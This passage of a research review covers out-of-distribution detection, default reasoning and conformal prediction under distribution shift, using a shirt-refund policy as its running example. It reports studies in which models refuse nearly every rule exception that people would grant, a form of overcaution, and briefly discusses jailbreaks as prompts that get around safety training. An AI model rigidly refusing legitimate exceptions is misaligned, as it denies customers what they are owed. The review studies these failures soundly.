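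Predicting errors directly is difficult. *TrustLoRA* (2025), which aims to reject both wrong answers and inputs from unknown classes, reports that covariate shift makes wrong answers much harder to separate from right ones. Novelty detectors don't solve this problem, since they generally do worse at predicting failures, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). Guérin and colleagues' proposal also needs labelled answers for testing, which nobody has for kinds of cases that nobody has thought of. A novelty detector is therefore crude but available, and it is worth having where unfamiliar inputs do produce more errors.

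### What counts as outside for a language model?

Researchers can usually list the images used to train an image classifier, but a language model's training text may cover much of the web, and its developer often doesn't disclose it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training blurs the line between inside and outside. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, tries to estimate where that line falls. It concludes that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlaps with a set of its images by no more than 5%, and it uses this as a premise for treating its images as unfamiliar to closed models too. Extending the result to closed models is a guess about their training data. Even an image that wasn't in a model's training data may closely resemble thousands that were.

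Most work on language models therefore compares inputs with a narrower set of data than the whole training distribution. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model adapted to summarise news that receives a recipe. The model has probably seen many recipes, but not in this task. Detecting the recipe is difficult because there is no fixed list of labels over which to measure the model's uncertainty, and the model produces separate activations for every token. Averaging these activations can hide the difference between the recipe and a news article. If half the tokens have a value of 3 on some feature and half have −3, the average is 0, the same as for a text in which every token has 0. *AP-OOD* instead learns how to weight the tokens, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation.

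The reference can also be whatever the system's owner decides to allow. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* trains a small extra model on how activations change from layer to layer for text in a chosen domain, and flags text that produces unusual changes. *Trust The Typical* (2026) represents each prompt in a safe collection as a point in 1,024-dimensional space. About 90% of the points lie in a shell around the average, so a prompt can be unusual because it is either too close to the average or too far from it.

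*Trust The Typical* also claims that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, are out-of-distribution by definition because they have to depart from natural language. This seems doubtful, since a role-play request in fluent English can be a jailbreak, and a harmless question in a rare dialect may be much further from the reference prompts.

It is also unclear whether adapting a model to a task helps detect unfamiliar cases. *Trust The Typical* cites evidence that general models keep different domains in tidy clusters, which further training on one task breaks up. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of Llama models in which further training on familiar data improved detection. Many users can't apply methods based on activations. The method in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple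 Testing* (2025) avoids activations for this reason, and it detects false answers rather than unfamiliar questions.

A detector for the shirt shop would most obviously compare each new message with the shop's past requests. It could refer a message to staff if it was about a broken kettle, or in a language that no customer has used before. It would probably accept the message from the customer whose shirt arrived torn, because it would look much like earlier messages about torn shirts. A threshold strict enough to flag her message might also flag a large share of the requests that the system handles correctly.

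## Does a system notice when a rule should not apply?

A novelty detector would probably accept the message about the shirt that arrived torn, because the words in it are familiar. To avoid the mistaken refusal, the system that applies the policy has to notice the one fact that stops the policy from applying. Logicians and philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly using examples about birds.

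### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" is a default rule, one that normally holds but has exceptions. If all we know about Tweety is that he is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that he flies. If we then learn that he is a penguin, we should withdraw the conclusion, although both premises are still true.

Deduction never requires this. Write Γ ⊢ φ when the conclusion φ follows deductively from a set of premises Γ. Deduction is monotonic, which means that for any further premises Δ,

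if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

Default reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can overturn a conclusion that the earlier ones supported. For example, a refusal under a returns policy may no longer follow once we learn more about the case. A proof that 68 + 57 = 125, by contrast, stays valid whatever else we learn.

John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) distinguishes rebutting from undercutting defeaters, terms that safety engineers have since adopted for doubts about their own arguments. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. If we infer that Tweety flies because he is a bird, then "Tweety is a penguin" is a rebutting defeater, because penguins don't fly. An undercutting defeater means that the reason no longer supports the conclusion, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Suppose a zookeeper chose Tweety by tossing a coin between a penguin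 and a parrot. Being a bird is then no longer a good reason to think that Tweety flies, but we have no better reason to think that he doesn't.

When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, our confidence that he flies should drop almost to zero, and we should answer "no". But when we learn about the coin toss, our confidence should drop to 50%, and we should say that we don't know. If the zookeeper then adds that the parrot won, that removes our reason for doubt, and we can conclude again that Tweety flies.

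Default rules can also conflict. The rule that penguins don't fly overrides the rule that birds fly because it is more specific. But sometimes neither rule is more specific. In the standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are normally pacifists while Republicans normally aren't. The cautious response is to draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist.

### A test built from the returns policy

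A defeasibility test uses matched cases to check whether a system withdraws a conclusion when it should and keeps it otherwise. To build one for the shirt shop, suppose the warehouse inspects each returned shirt and records its condition. Suppose also that refusing is right for 50% of all returned shirts and for 90% of those recorded as "torn", since the other 10% were already torn when the customer received them. These invented percentages let us work out how confidence should change.

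| Case | What the system learns | Right response | Confidence that refusing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The record for the customer's shirt says "torn" | Refuse | 90% |
| Irrelevant fact | The base case, and the shirt is blue | Refuse | 90% |
| Rebutting fact | The base case, and the courier's photograph shows the tear at delivery | Refund | About 5% |
| Undercutting fact | The base case, and the warehouse mixed up that day's records | Inspect the shirt again | About 50% |
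| Restoring fact | The rebutting case, but the photograph turns out to show another customer's parcel | Refuse | 90% |

The photograph is evidence that the customer should get her money back, whereas the mix-up only means that the record may describe somebody else's shirt. After a mix-up, confidence should therefore return to the rate for all returned shirts.

A system that refuses everyone gets three of these five cases right. A system that grants a refund whenever a message contains an unusual detail gets the photograph case right and the blue shirt case wrong. A tester should therefore count a set as passed only if the system handles every case in it correctly. The tester should also write many sets in different words, because a system might otherwise pass by reacting to a phrase such as "at delivery".

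The tester should also record how much the system's confidence changes. Suppose the system still wrongly refuses after receiving the photograph, but its confidence falls from 90% to 55%. Shop staff who check every decision below 80% would catch the error, but they would miss it if confidence stayed at 90%.

None of the studies below runs the whole test, but each covers part of it.

### Penguins and zarpies

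*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models, the newest from 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. A typical question asks whether we can reasonably infer from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" that David has a tail. The models had to answer "yes" or "no". Each pattern had 20 such questions and 20 more about invented kinds such as "zarpies", where a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about real animals.

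The main scores cover 15 patterns, including one negated version, on which the experts' published judgements are uncontroversial. Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.0%, and five other models exceeded 90%. Scores near 80% are less impressive than they look, because the right answer is "yes" in 12 of the 15 patterns and always answering "yes" would score about 80%. Phi-2 and a Llama 2 model scored almost exactly 80%.

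One pattern directly tests whether models notice that a rule has been defeated. The premises are that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, and the question is whether we can infer that Tweety flies. The models were right 87% of the time on average, but this is the easiest possible defeater because the premises contain the answer. On the conflict over Nixon, different versions of GPT-4 scored from below chance to 100%. None of the patterns includes an undercutting fact about the individual in the question. In the closest one, block A may be an exception to a rule, but the question is about block B, so the right response is to ignore the possible exception.

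The stronger models generally ignored irrelevant facts, with some odd exceptions. In one pattern, a model is told that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. It should still infer that B is on the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse than chance on this pattern, although the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got 75%.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also checked whether models treat default rules as universal ones. "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but not if the first premise is only "Cats are cute". When asked whether such conclusions follow deductively, the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time with either premise. A system that treats a returns policy as universal has no reason to check for exceptions. But the models may not have taken "deductively" in its strict sense, or may simply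 have favoured "yes". They did usually withdraw the conclusion about Tweety when a premise contradicted it.

Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering made many of the better ones less accurate. Among the 18 that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points. Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2, all older open models, account for more than half of the total fall. Without them, the average fall is about 5.6 points. Both versions of GPT-4o improved, one by 17 points.

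The researchers read through the errors of three models. In some replies, the model treated an exception as if it refuted the rule, or required deductive proof where the question called only for a reasonable inference. In others, it rejected a rule because the property might not be common enough, or reached a conclusion that didn't fit its own steps. These models are now outdated, and newer ones trained specifically on reasoning may not share the weakness.

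The experts' answers may also not be the only sensible ones. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, the experts conclude that Fido is hairy. In older experiments, people often resisted drawing such conclusions about an individual that had already broken another rule.

### Revising an answer over several turns

A customer may mention the deciding fact only in her third message, after the system has told her that it will refuse her request, and the system then has to revise its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this kind of revision with a program that generates conversations about things with invented names. Each conversation begins with some default rules and a question, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a second program works out the right answer from everything the model has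 received so far. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions in total.

In the default-reasoning conversations, the rules form a chain, such as "red objects are generally cubic" and "cubic objects are generally heavy." The model also has to label each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. In the inheritance conversations, properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them.

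Sadhu and colleagues compared how accurately models answered after a fact that supported their previous "yes" and after one that defeated it. In default reasoning, GPT-5.1 without a reasoning mode was right after 97% of the supporting facts and 3.5% of the defeating ones. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, was right after 87% and 20.3%, although it correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening. The researchers call this difference in accuracy confirmation bias, and it was significant in 17 of 19 comparisons. They conclude from the labels that several models can identify a defeater but then fail to revise their answer.

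Pollock's distinction may offer another explanation. Suppose a red object turns out to be an exception to the rule that red objects are cubic. We lose our reason to think it is heavy but gain no reason to think it isn't, so "unknown" seems at least as good an answer as "no". The paper describes the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no". If answers were scored that way, a model that treated the exception as undercutting would have labelled it "weakening", answered "unknown" and lost the point.

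The paper reports that the models kept answering "yes", but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish that mistake from the milder one of answering "unknown". Two results for GPT-5-mini suggest that at least some of its errors were of the milder kind. It kept its initial answer in only about 2% of the default-reasoning conversations in which the right answer changed. In the inheritance conversations, where each defeating fact is that a category lacks the property in question, it answered correctly after 99.7% of these facts.

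The labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the models had to give the label before the answer instead of after it, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Answering the main question first seems to have helped these models judge what the new fact did.

Reasoning made a large difference in Qwen3-32B, the one model the researchers tested both with and without it. With thinking mode off, the model was 67 points more accurate after supporting facts than after defeating ones. With it on, the difference was less than one point. The parameters were the same, so this is good evidence that a model can miss a defeating fact when it answers directly and use it correctly when it works through the rules first.

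The conversations also contain irrelevant facts. In a branching family tree, a fact about a neighbouring branch should not change the answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer after 36% of such facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 would have looked excellent on a test made only of irrelevant facts.

### A familiar illness with one decisive change

In practice, the deciding fact often appears among many others that point to a different answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,383 pairs of medical cases. In one pair, the original case describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden stabbing chest pain and shortness of breath. He and a family member have both had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The edited case changes only his own history, from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein, and the right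 diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

The edit removes support for the original diagnosis and adds support for a rival, so it should be easier to act on than a rebutting fact added to an otherwise unchanged case. The table shows how three leading models from 2025 performed. The last three columns cover only the pairs in which the model got the original case right.

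| Model | Original case right | Edited case: right | Edited case: kept the original diagnosis | Edited case: some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20.5% | 60.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29.4% | 43.0% | 27.7% |

All three models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Scores on the original cases are low partly because Chen and colleagues kept only hard ones, in which the source data gave the right diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability. The answers to the edited cases can be disputed. A doctor would want a scan of the young man's chest before settling on a diagnosis, for example. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

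The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. On average, then, these models accepted the new diagnosis in at least two thirds of the pairs when someone proposed it. But when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, they still gave the original one in 46–61% of the pairs whose original case they had diagnosed correctly. A hospital might therefore get more from such a model by asking it to check a specific alternative diagnosis than by asking whether it is sure.

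Chen and colleagues also examined where the reasoning went wrong. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the deciding evidence in its reasoning. In the rest, it mentioned the evidence but gave it too little thought or explained it away. GPT-5 classified these errors, and people checked only some of the classifications, so the exact split is uncertain.

Qwen3-32B got both cases right in 11.9% of pairs. An elaborate procedure that made it look for evidence against each candidate diagnosis raised this to 19.9%, and to 24.2% when the system could also draw on past cases. Even then, it failed to get both cases right in about three quarters of pairs.

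*MedEinst* has no pairs in which the edit is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so we can't tell how many of the "other" diagnoses in the table came from a poor response to the new evidence and how many from a general tendency to change the answer whenever the text changes.

### When people would bend the rule

DiSorbo and colleagues asked 303 people and 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to decide what to do in ten scenarios, each with six versions of the exception. The torn shirt is one version of one scenario. In another scenario, a friend who wants flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the price ranges from $10.01 to $25 across the versions.

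People considered how serious the breach was. If the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3% would buy it. When a pizza chain's delivery limit was ten miles, 59.6% would deliver to a customer 0.01 miles beyond it, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles beyond it. The models refused in nearly every case. Google's were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people in 48 of the 60 versions.

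Telling the models to use an ethical framework barely helped. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour when asked to judge the one-cent overspend by its consequences, saying that the friend might be upset. It also refused when asked to judge the overspend by the virtues, saying that respecting the limit showed integrity. Reasoning in writing gave only the small improvement described in the first section.

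Further training on people's answers did much more. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rates and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

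Just 50 explanations per scenario helped GPT-4o greatly. Gemini did slightly better with 303 plain answers than with 303 explanations, so explanations aren't always necessary. The last row matters most for novel cases. For instance, a model that learned from the flour scenario also moved closer to people's answers about shirts and pizzas. It refused more often when the breach was more severe, so it hadn't simply become more lenient.

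A system that always gave the majority's answer would still be 27.3 points away from people on the torn shirt, because 27.3% of them would have refused. The original models mostly ran with randomness off, so they tended to give the same answer every time, while the retrained ones ran with it on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied answers rather than better ones. With randomness off, each retrained model usually gave a fixed answer to a given version, but overall they still refused far less than before retraining.

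The study also leaves out two of the cases in the defeasibility test. In all six versions of the shirt scenario, the shirt arrived damaged or creased. No version adds an irrelevant detail, and none has a matching customer who tore the shirt herself, so we can't tell whether a retrained model would grant her a refund too.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect without training. His prompt makes the model identify the purpose of the request, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of following and breaking it. GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 19 of 20 scenarios with this prompt, compared with 16 without it and 15 when he only asked for step-by-step thinking. This is weak evidence, because one person wrote the scenarios and decided the right answers, and the prompt improved the score by only three or four scenarios.

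### Noticing an exception without authority to grant it

With Khan's prompt, GPT-4o failed only one scenario, in which a user asks a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had decided beforehand that the assistant should agree, but the model classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan then described the refusal as the better behaviour, so a mismatch with his answer key is weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

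The same objection applies to the shirt refund. A shop may not want its system to grant exceptions at all, because customers can invent convincing stories and the system can't examine the shirt. A human assistant without authority to grant refunds would also have to refuse. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where an exception has legal consequences or affects many other people. They also point out that professionals may follow policy more closely than the American online workers they surveyed.

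This is a good reason not to count every refusal as a failure, but it concerns a system's authority rather than its ability to notice exceptions. A system that can't authorize a refund can still pass the case to staff and note that the shirt arrived torn. In Britain, it should at least not tell the customer that she has no right to her money, since the shop's policy can't take that right away.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't separate these two abilities, but the models' explanations sometimes do. OpenAI's o1 refused the shirt because it wasn't in its original condition, and didn't mention how the damage had happened. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, but mentioned that the difference was only one cent and recommended telling the friend about the price. GPT-4o's refusal looks like a decision to stay within instructions, although an explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

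A better test would have separate questions about what the policy normally requires, whether any fact in the case casts doubt on that result, and what the system may do about it. It would also allow referral to a person as an answer. A shop could then use more training or reasoning if the system fails to notice exceptions, and change its permissions if it lacks authority. If the system can't tell a tear on arrival from a blue shirt, more authority would only lead it to grant refunds wrongly instead of refusing them wrongly.

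### Does confidence fall when the rule loses its support?

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) comes closest to measuring how confidence changes when a case contains a reason not to apply a rule. Nazzal wrote 45 short cases in which an older patient's memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. The cases varied in how strong the evidence was and whether it was clear, incomplete or mixed with signs of the other condition. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, judged each case under three wordings of the prompt and stated its confidence. The table shows the cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's.

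| Evidence | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 85.0% |
| Incomplete | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Conflicting | 44.4% | 72.8% |

Conflicting evidence reduced accuracy by 56 points but confidence by only 12. Missing information reduced confidence more, although it hurt accuracy much less. If this pattern held generally, confidence would be a poor signal of exceptions like the torn shirt, where the message contains a fact that conflicts with the usual answer rather than leaving information out.

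But each row covers only nine answers, three for each of three cases, so one unusual case could have produced the result. Across all the cases with a definite answer, the model made seven errors, five in the bottom row and two in the row above. Its confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.876), but a good overall score can hide problems in the cases where the evidence conflicts.

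Sadhu and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, but they report it only for branching family trees, not for the default-reasoning conversations, where revision failed most often. Most models gave the correct answer less probability when a relevant fact concerned a category further from the one in the question. The correlation between probability and distance was −0.30 for Gemma-4-31B, though GPT-5.1 showed a slight trend in the other direction. They don't report whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

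The other studies recorded only answers. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked a model the same question many times, as did DiSorbo and colleagues, but the share of refusals measures how consistently a model refuses, not how likely a refusal is to be right. Chen and colleagues describe larger models as overconfident without reporting any confidence figures. One model kept the diagnosis of a collapsed lung for the young man with a history of a blood clot. The published results don't show whether its confidence stayed the same or dropped, say from 90% to 50%, which would have warned a doctor to look again.

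## What can be guaranteed beyond the training data?

A system may stay confident even when an exception to its rule applies. Statistical guarantees don't depend on its confidence falling in such cases. Testing the system on labelled cases gives an error rate that holds whatever rule the system has learned, provided the new cases are related to the tested ones in a specified way.

### A guarantee from ranks

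Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, turns a system's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the developer keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them for calibration. Each gets a score that is high if the system found the right answer implausible, such as

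score = 1 − (probability the system gave to the right answer)

Suppose the shirt shop has 99 calibration cases and accepts a 10% error rate. The method assumes that these cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. This is true if they all come independently from the same distribution. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. That happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, which is therefore the cut-off. With m calibration cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

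k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The shop doesn't know the right answer to the new request, so it keeps every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. Say the cut-off is 0.85 and the system gives "refuse" 70%, "inspect" 20% and "refund" 10%. The scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the set contains "refuse" and "inspect". With only eight calibration cases, k would be 9. There is no ninth score, so the set would have to contain every answer.

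This argument works for any network, even one that guesses. Its sets will still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they will be too large to be useful.

### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over the random choice of both the calibration cases and the new case (Tibshirani, 2022, *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*). With any particular 99 calibration cases, the true coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

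More importantly, it is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose exceptions such as shirts that arrived torn make up 2% of the calibration cases. The sets contain the right answer for 30% of the exceptions and 91.2% of the ordinary cases, so overall coverage is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 91.2% ≈ 90%

If a careless new courier then raises the share of exceptions to 40%, coverage becomes

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 91.2% ≈ 67%

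The guarantee fails because the new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases, even though the system and the right answer to each request haven't changed.

If the shop can recognise exceptions, it can calculate a separate cut-off for them. With 20 exceptions among 1,000 calibration cases, the cut-off would be the 19th smallest of their 20 scores. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, which holds even if the proportion of exceptions changes. But somebody has to define the groups beforehand.

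### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a changed mix by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration)

In the example, each exception gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20 and each ordinary case gets 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. Among 1,000 calibration cases, the 20 exceptions have a total weight of 400 and the 980 ordinary cases have 600. The old cut-off covers 30% of the exceptions and 91.2% of the ordinary cases. Together these have a weight of about 667 out of 1,000, which matches the coverage of 67%.

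The weighted method raises the cut-off until the calibration scores at or below it have 90% of the total weight. The total also includes the new case's own weight, as if its score were infinite. If the new case is an exception, the total is 1,020 and the cut-off must cover 918. The ordinary cases total only 600, so the cut-off must also cover at least 16 of the 20 exceptions. This restores coverage to at least 90% on average, provided the weights are correct.

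The result now depends heavily on 20 cases. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this, and it is about 120 even though the shop labelled 1,000 cases. With only 100 calibration cases, two of them exceptions, the total weight including a new exception would be 120, and the cut-off would have to cover 108 of it. The calibration cases weigh only 100 in total, so the method would return every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

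Weighting can't help if exceptions never occurred in the calibration data. Their weight would be 0.40 divided by zero, and no calibration score shows how the system treats them.

Weighting also fails if nothing in the input identifies the exceptions. Suppose customers write only "my shirt is torn", whether or not it arrived that way. The weight depends only on the message, so both kinds of case get the same weight. If the mix of messages stays the same, every weight is 1 and coverage stays at 67%.

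Weighting fails under concept shift too. If the shop rewrites its policy and the messages stay the same, the weights stay at 1, but the calibration scores measure the plausibility the system assigned to the old answers, so coverage could fall as low as zero.

Developers rarely know the weights. They usually train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones and estimate the weights from its probabilities. This needs no labels for the new cases, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

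### A bound for any kind of change

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, limit how far coverage can fall without assuming covariate shift. If someone fixes weights w_i between 0 and 1 in advance, then

(1 − α) − coverage ≤ Σ w_i d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i)

Z is the list of all calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same list with the new case and case i swapped. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

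In the shop example, with all the weights equal to 1, each distance is 0.38, the difference between 40% and 2%. The bound therefore guarantees coverage of at least about 52%, and the actual coverage is 67%. We can calculate this only because we know from the example how often exceptions occur in use and that nothing else has changed. The distance depends on right answers as well as inputs, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate it without the right answers to the new cases.

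*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares two distributions only by how often a quantity falls below each possible value. This distance is often much smaller, so the bounds are generally tighter. But using them still requires knowing the distance or assuming a limit on it.

### Language models on a new subject

Lin and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 16 open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now old. They used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The target was for the predicted set of answers to include the correct one 90% of the time. For every model, standard conformal prediction fell well below this target on some pairs, and for several models it did so on more than half.

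Estimating how probable a whole question is would be impractical, so Lin and colleagues represent each question as a list of 384 numbers that reflects its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell the two subjects apart, which gives the weights. They replace the new question's weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions to stop the method from returning every answer when the subjects differ greatly. Median coverage rose for every model, mostly because of gains on subject pairs where the standard method had failed, and the answer sets grew only modestly.

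With this replacement, the guarantee is no longer exact. The theorem still subtracts a total variation term like the one in the earlier bound, so coverage can be below 90% by an unknown amount. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, which a shop wouldn't have for the first request of a new kind.

### Molecules unlike the earlier ones

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights to make the calibration cases resemble the new ones on average across a very wide range of features. It caps every weight at 30. The selective version also drops new cases that the calibration cases can't match well. In the experiments, it kept half of the new cases.

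They tested this on predictions of five molecular properties, using the 15% of molecules least like the average one as the new cases. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between target and actual coverage for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Property | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Selective, half the molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
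| Entering the brain from the blood | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Blocking HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Causing mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Harm to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Weights from a classifier made the HIV predictions worse than using no weights. Even the selective method was off by 21 points when predicting whether a molecule enters the brain. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that the selective method reduces the average gap by 55% compared with an earlier method, but the earlier method was applied to all the molecules. When kernel matching is also applied to all of them, the reduction is about 19%.

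They also prove a limit on the coverage error. One term in that limit is at least 5/√(effective sample size), which is about 46 percentage points for the shop's effective sample size of 120. The theorem helps explain why concentrated weights cause trouble, but the limit is too loose to reassure the shop.

### Engineering predictions beyond the tested range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven sets of engineering data. Each method predicts a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, by giving an interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time. Under soft shift, some conditions become more common but none are new. Under hard shift, the new cases mostly lie outside the range of the training data, such as concrete older than any in training. In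 two of the seven sets, the inputs overlap with those in training but their relation to the answer changes. The table gives average coverage for five of the methods.

| Method | Familiar cases | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal, with intervals that vary in width | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal, on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
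| Ensemble of networks, not conformal | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% |

A conformal method can fail almost completely, as it did on the data on buildings. The models learned to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and were then tested on buildings with ratios of 40%. Decision-tree models give the same prediction for every input beyond their last split, so they predicted about 22.8 kWh/m² when the actual average was 25.4. Conformal calibration widened their intervals only as much as familiar buildings required, and the intervals contained the correct value in at most 4% of cases. A Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain far from its data, did better on average, but some of its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values.

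Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five sets where the new cases lay outside the training range. Abstaining is right outside that range, because the calibration cases provide no information there. But abstention wasn't a reliable warning. On the concrete-strength data, the method answered 3% of the cases, and its intervals contained the correct strength in only 67% of those.

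Better estimates of the weights wouldn't have made the method answer more often. Under soft shift, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six of the data sets, and the method abstained slightly more with these than with estimated ones (28% compared with 26%). It abstained because the effective sample size was small.

Where the relation between input and answer had changed, the weighted method had no guarantee, yet its intervals contained the right number in 97% and 95% of the cases it answered. Predictions without a guarantee can still be good, but someone has to check them against labelled cases.

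Exchangeability can also fail without any shift. In one data set of repeated measurements of jet engines, split conformal prediction covered 90% of measurements from new engines when the calibration measurements came from engines that were also in the training data, and 96% when they came from separate engines. A shop that receives several messages about each parcel should likewise keep all messages about one parcel together when it divides its data.

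### The same questions with different settings

A guarantee can fail even if the cases stay the same and the model isn't retrained. Operators often quantize a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or change its temperature. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of these settings.

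Changing the temperature changes the scores. Suppose a wrong answer has a logit of 2 and the right answer has a logit of 0. At a temperature of 2, the right answer has a probability of 27% and a score of 0.73. At 0.5, its probability is 1.8% and its score is 0.98. If the developer chose a cut-off of 0.9 at a temperature of 2, it would include the right answer at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5.

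On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with heavily quantized parameters, and the target coverage was 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, 63.9% when it used other settings, and 50.8% when it used the worst settings for each model. The effect was much smaller on some other tests and varied greatly between models, so an operator can't assume that a change of settings that was harmless for one test or model will be harmless for another.

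Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage almost everywhere by calculating a cut-off for each combination of settings and using the largest. This makes the prediction sets larger and protects only against settings that somebody has already tried. An operator who knows the settings in use can recalibrate with them instead.

### What unlabelled cases can't show

All these corrections work from unlabelled new cases. A bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Ben-David and colleagues, separates what such cases can reveal from what they can't. For any rule h in a class H,

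error in use ≤ error on familiar cases + D + λ

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often two rules disagree on familiar cases and how often they disagree in use. Unlabelled cases are enough to estimate it. λ is the smallest sum of the error on familiar cases and the error in use that any single rule in H can achieve. Estimating λ requires labelled cases from both settings.

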